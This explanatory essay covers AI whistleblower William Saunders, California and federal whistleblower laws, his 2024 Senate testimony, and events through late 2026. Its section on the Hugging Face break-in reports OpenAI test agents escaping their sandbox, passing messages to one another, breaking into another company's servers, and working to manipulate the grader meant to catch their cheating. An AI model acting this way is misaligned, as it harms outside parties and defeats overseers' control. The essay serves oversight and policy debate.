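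But when employees leave, fewer people remain to defend the policies they changed from inside, as Saunders's own account illustrates. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks the risks of AI systems up to a level called Critical, which covers dangers to humanity as a whole. Saunders was disturbed that the first draft did not say whether the company would release a system it knew to be Critical. A senior executive asked him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical systems unless OpenAI could lower the risk, and the company made that commitment. By August 2024, many or all of those who had spoken up were gone. The chief executive, who could overrule the Safety Advisory Group, still made the main decision on whether a system was safe enough.

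### California's SB 1047

Saunders wanted an outside check on such decisions, and in August 2024 California's legislature was considering one. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to publish safety protocols. It would also have protected staff who warned the state's Attorney General of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if no one had broken a law. OpenAI opposed the bill. Saunders and Kokotajlo responded on 22 August with the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature's leaders.

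OpenAI preferred federal rules. The two men replied that the federal proposals it cited neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and that Congress could override California if it ever acted. They dismissed the warning that developers would leave the state, since the bill applied to anyone doing business there. They also pointed out that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required, and argued that the company opposed having to show the public that it was keeping its promises. They alleged that GPT-4 had gone into use in India in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures, and gave this as a reason to doubt voluntary promises.

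Saunders also criticised Anthropic, which had successfully pushed to remove a proposed state office of AI experts. Anthropic had argued that the office's vague mandate could lead it to harm smaller developers or hold back innovation. Saunders agreed that the office might have worked badly, but noted that it would only have advised the Attorney General and could not have imposed fines. He also doubted that the threat of lawsuits after a disaster would keep companies careful. He expected the first AI catastrophe to come from someone who miscalculated the risk or did not believe in it, and he thought the threat would not deter such a person.

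The bill protected only disclosures to government officials, and Saunders and Kokotajlo praised this limit as part of a careful balance with companies' intellectual property. The protection was much narrower than the fourth principle they had signed in June, which would have covered publication. They were evidently willing to accept less from a law than they asked companies to offer voluntarily.

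The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out models by their size and cost, not by whether people used them in high-risk settings, so it could give the public a false sense of security.

Saunders wrote in his essay that he meant to help build expertise in government or civil society instead of joining another AI company. His later work at METR fits that plan. As of April 2026, the William_S account on LessWrong listed no posts newer than the essay.

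### Whistleblower law since 2024

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. It protects AI company staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. This partly meets the second principle of the 2024 letter. But as Sayidali and colleagues point out, the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Someone who has noticed only an early warning sign may struggle to show that the danger meets this threshold.

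The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, comes closer to the signatories' argument. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have had protection under that standard for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe for it to apply.

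In October 2026, three House members introduced a bill to protect staff who disclose wrongdoing at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill would cover much more than AI, but because it focuses on wrongdoing, it may again leave out risks that are still legal.

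European law has gone further on public disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive can protect people who go public if the authorities have not acted appropriately on their reports, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. This closely resembles the fourth principle, but it applies only to breaches of law. The AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. The EU has dealt with part of the signatories' complaint by regulating these risks.

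Even under a good law, an employee may be unable to prove why they were fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns had nothing to do with her departure.

### The dismissals of October 2026

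A similar dispute followed on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

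Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their own account in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies about a week later. Their cases differ:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident that July. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He said the company told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. He maintained that he had followed the rules as they stood, while OpenAI was still writing new ones.
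- Balesni was working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to human inspection. He said that senior leaders knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the company's IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She said that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

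All three denied leaking a story about new AI designs to the press and said the leak had damaged their own work. Balesni said on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no further details.

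Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, drew attention to the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September, Altman had called giving independent evaluators employee-like access "a great idea". At the end of the month, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later. Koch and Scorah support AI whistleblowers for a living. The sequence does not prove a motive, but it makes the lack of published evidence more awkward for OpenAI.

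In Korbak and Balesni's cases, the two explanations may describe the same conduct. A researcher who gives an outside evaluator details of an incident is doing safety work and also handling confidential information. Whether this breaks a rule depends on what the company has authorised. By Wang's account, her case involved no outside contact, so it fits less well with the claim that OpenAI was punishing such work.

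The four principles would not clearly have protected them. The third lets staff take concerns to an independent organisation such as METR, but only if they protect trade secrets. The fourth covers confidential information, but it was written for people who go public after other processes have failed, not for those who talk to evaluators as part of their job. SB 53 does not help much either, because the recipients it names do not include private evaluators.

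On the first principle, things had improved since 2024. The three criticised OpenAI publicly within about a week of losing their jobs. Two years earlier, anyone who did so risked losing their vested equity under the exit agreement. Korbak and colleagues also mention a petition called Pacing the Frontier, signed by 394 OpenAI employees. But they feared that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

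## His Senate testimony of September 2024, compared with the record

On 17 September 2024, less than four weeks after he and Kokotajlo wrote to California's governor, Saunders testified under oath at *Oversight of AI* (2024), a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that the AI executives who had testified before always seemed to have a financial interest in what they were saying, and that this panel could test their promises.

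The other three witnesses had also worked in the industry. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, had left Google and was working on AI ethics at Hugging Face. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

### Two forecasts

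In his written testimony, Saunders called it "plausible" that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, though significant gaps remained. He gave a probability only at the end of the hearing, when Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said he had put the odds of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" emerging in roughly three years at 10% or more, but that it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

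Many headlines reported only the first statement, which on its own sounds like a prediction that AGI would arrive by 2027. The two statements also differ in subject, because a system could be catastrophically dangerous, for instance by being very good at hacking, without outperforming people at most kinds of work.

Saunders's three-year forecast period ends in September 2027. If nothing of the kind has appeared by then, that will be only slight evidence against his 10% estimate, because he gave that outcome a 90% chance and someone who had put the chance of it appearing at 1% would have given it 99%, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. If it does appear, the ratio will be 10 to 1 in his favour. His case for preparing did not depend on the danger being likely, since he had written in August that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test.

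His dates for AGI were within the range other insiders gave. In her written testimony, Toner (2024) told the senators that many people at the leading companies expected AGI within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

By OpenAI's definition, AGI had not arrived by early December 2026. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of them met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The same month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Saunders's description of AGI within three years as "plausible" still looks fair. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, six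 months after those three years end.

### The gold medal

Saunders's main evidence of rapid progress was the performance of OpenAI's new system, o1, in an international computer science competition he had trained for years to enter in high school. He told the senators that o1 had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal, and had done better than he did.

This overstated the result. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had described it five days earlier. The company trained o1 further on programming and had it compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. It reached 362.14 points, just above the gold medal line, only when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem.

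The limit matters because the olympiad counts a contestant's best score on each part of a problem. With 10,000 attempts, a model that produces one correct program among thousands of wrong ones gets full marks without having to identify the correct one, whereas with 50 it has to select its submissions well. OpenAI's selection method added nearly 60 points compared with submitting at random, but the system still fell well short of gold.

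Saunders was wrong about what o1 had done, but his claim became true of later models within a year. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3, the successor to o1, scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions each. At the 2025 olympiad, an OpenAI system earned a gold-level score within the contestants' limits and finished behind only five of the 330 human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*.

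### Help with biological weapons

Saunders described o1 more accurately when he discussed biology. He said it was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This closely follows OpenAI's finding in the system card, its report on the model's safety tests. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* quotes the finding.

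OpenAI rated the risk from o1 as medium. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reports the company's reasons for not rating it higher, which were that experts already know a great deal and that non-experts could not use the model to create a threat. A rating of High would have triggered the commitment that Saunders had argued for, and OpenAI could not have released the model without first lowering the risk (OpenAI, 2024). A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, disputed the claim about non-experts. It accepted that o1 had helped trained experts more than Google did, but argued that the tests did not settle whether it could also help novices.

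Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) later tested novices in a real laboratory, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

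So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Participants with AI got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, AI often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

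The trial tested novices doing laboratory work, while Saunders had spoken of experts and planning, so it does not contradict him. It is evidence against stronger versions of the warning, at least for models of that time, which are now more than a year old. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that model as having reached the company's risk threshold for help with existing chemical or biological weapons.

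### Security and release dates

Saunders's most alarming claim was that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers at the company bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not allege that anyone had stolen them. He gave no dates or technical details, which may have been prudent but leaves outsiders with little to check. He suggested that the weaknesses lasted because OpenAI valued what it called research velocity and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow its researchers down.

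His account of safety testing has more support. Saunders said that OpenAI would promise customers a release date and only then decide how much safety work to do, subject to office politics. Toner wrote that in some companies launch dates dictated "how much safety work can be crammed in beforehand". Asked for examples, she cited two public reports. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. And OpenAI had launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, after which staff raised concerns that the company had not fully carried out its safety commitments.

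Toner's support is only partly independent. She had left the board before the GPT-4o launch, and Saunders had already raised the India case in his letter to Newsom. She also avoided accusing OpenAI of lying. Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurance to the Senate that the company tested extensively and consulted outside experts before each release, and asked her whether it was accurate. She said the company's activities could be described that way, but that the question was how much testing was enough and who decided.

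The o1 release shows how hard this is to judge from outside. OpenAI (2024) stated in its *o1 System Card* that outside testers had access to versions of the model from early August to mid-September. The public release was on 12 September, so testing continued until about that day. A company working to a fixed date would produce such a schedule, but so might one that kept testing for as long as it could.

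### The break-in at Hugging Face

Saunders had named autonomous cyberattacks as one way AGI could cause a catastrophe. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she testified beside him. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

OpenAI gave a fuller account the next month in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had been testing the hacking skills of several models, chiefly an experimental one that it never intended to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some that were stuck found flaws in shared software and used them to get online and leave messages for one another. They divided up the work and searched other companies' systems for the answers. They eventually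 ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that they probably lacked permission, and a few refused to take part.

Much of this effort was pointless. Many agents already had an answer but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, said that even after finding the answers, agents kept working together to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them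 cheating. Saunders had warned the senators about systems that "can find novel ways to manipulate their supervisors".

His criticism of OpenAI's priorities also looks stronger after the incident. An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these findings were. The company had programs that monitor a model's reasoning for misconduct but did not run them on this test. It later found that they would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. In July it announced strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity". Saunders had said that the pursuit of speed held security back.

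The incident was still far from the catastrophe he feared. The damage was limited, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do. When it later gave models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure on this test fell more than a hundredfold. The trouble also came during testing, not after release from a model that had tested well.

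The 10% forecast is harder to score because Saunders did not define how dangerous a system would have to be. He spoke of something that *could be* catastrophically dangerous, so he could be right without a catastrophe happening. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its coming Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities", apparently referring to the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. If they do, the forecast may have come true in about two years.

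### Testing by outsiders

Besides protection for whistleblowers, Saunders asked Congress for three main things. He wanted the law to require testing by people outside the company that built a system, both before and after release, with the results shared. He wanted companies to be required to disclose more about their work. He also wanted an independent organisation to oversee them, as Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed in a draft framework that included licences for developers of high-risk AI.

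Saunders wanted the strictest requirements to apply only to developers whose systems had reached a dangerous level of ability in testing, for example at helping novices make biological weapons. Toner called such arrangements if-then commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntary versions, but no law enforced them. Without legal enforcement, Saunders expected companies to make bad decisions when they had to weigh a system that had cost billions of dollars against unresolved safety questions.

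This design spares harmless systems most of the burden, but if testers miss a dangerous ability, the duties never begin. Independent testers would be less likely to rush to meet a launch date, but they too could miss abilities that a model hides. Toner described the science of measuring AI's risks as extremely immature, with no agreed method.

The Hugging Face incident exposed another gap, because tests before release would not necessarily have covered an experimental model that was never going to be released. Toner's proposal came closer to covering it, since she also wanted companies to report on their internal use of AI. Cotra told Axios that better-secured test environments would not be enough either, because more capable agents would keep looking for holes. She wanted minimum standards for training models that are not inclined to cheat, and rules that apply to every company.

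### Would rules harm innovation?

Blumenthal asked all four witnesses about the objection that regulation would slow American companies down. Saunders replied that a large AI disaster would harm innovation far more than regulation would, just as Chernobyl had harmed nuclear power. He also said everyone could lose the race with other countries if a foreign government stole an advanced system before anyone understood its dangers, because each side would then fear the other's use of it. He said a country could not keep a lead without being very careful about security. He thought clear rules would also help companies, because they would know the requirements before spending money on a dangerous system.

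The Chernobyl argument is a reason to think voluntary restraint may fail. One company's disaster would damage the whole industry, but each company keeps the gains from releasing early. The argument doesn't support any particular rule, since a badly designed rule could slow useful work without making a disaster less likely.

Toner said a rule could encourage innovation, as when regulators made banks pay for credit card fraud and the banks developed better card security. She thought people used competition with China as an all-purpose excuse, since China regulated AI heavily itself and was struggling with a weak economy and American limits on chip exports. Mitchell preferred laws that set goals, such as fairness or privacy, and let developers work out how to meet them, because a law that dictated methods could backfire. If it forbade a system to infer people's gender, for example, developers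 might be unable to check whether the system discriminated by gender.

Mitchell also doubted the goal of AGI, which Saunders took as his starting point. She said she did not know what human-level intelligence meant for an AI system, and that pursuing AGI "might be inherently problematic" if developers did not specify its tasks. She suggested building separate models for particular tasks, which people could test more thoroughly and control more easily.

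The olympiad results show why companies are unlikely to take that advice. OpenAI's specially trained system came in the middle of the field in 2024, and a year later its general-purpose models won gold. But Mitchell's argument was about control, so better performance does not refute it. A model built only to summarise documents would have been much less likely to break into another company.

Harris thought senators did not need to settle when AGI would arrive. He had worked on deepfakes and bias, but he wanted much the same laws as researchers who feared human extinction: licences, legal liability for harm, and labels on AI-generated content. He insisted that these laws be binding. He said he had seen lobbyists in California persuade legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute.

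### What companies and governments have adopted

Shortly before the hearing, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Toner welcomed the agreements but said their success would depend on details such as how early and how fully the institute could examine the models.

Outside access has since grown, mostly by voluntary agreement. Altman followed Anthropic's example in September 2026 by promising independent evaluators more access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and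 Goodfire as the four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

This resembles Mitchell's suggestion to the senators that government staff bound by confidentiality agreements might work inside AI companies. But the embedded assessors come from private organisations, and OpenAI agrees the scope of their work. They publish their own findings, but the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Saunders had wanted the law to require such tests, so that access would not depend on a company's goodwill.

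The White House has asked for commitments but has not made them law. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

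The European Union has come closer to having the kind of overseer Saunders described. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. By October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which would leave the Commission without authority over internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.
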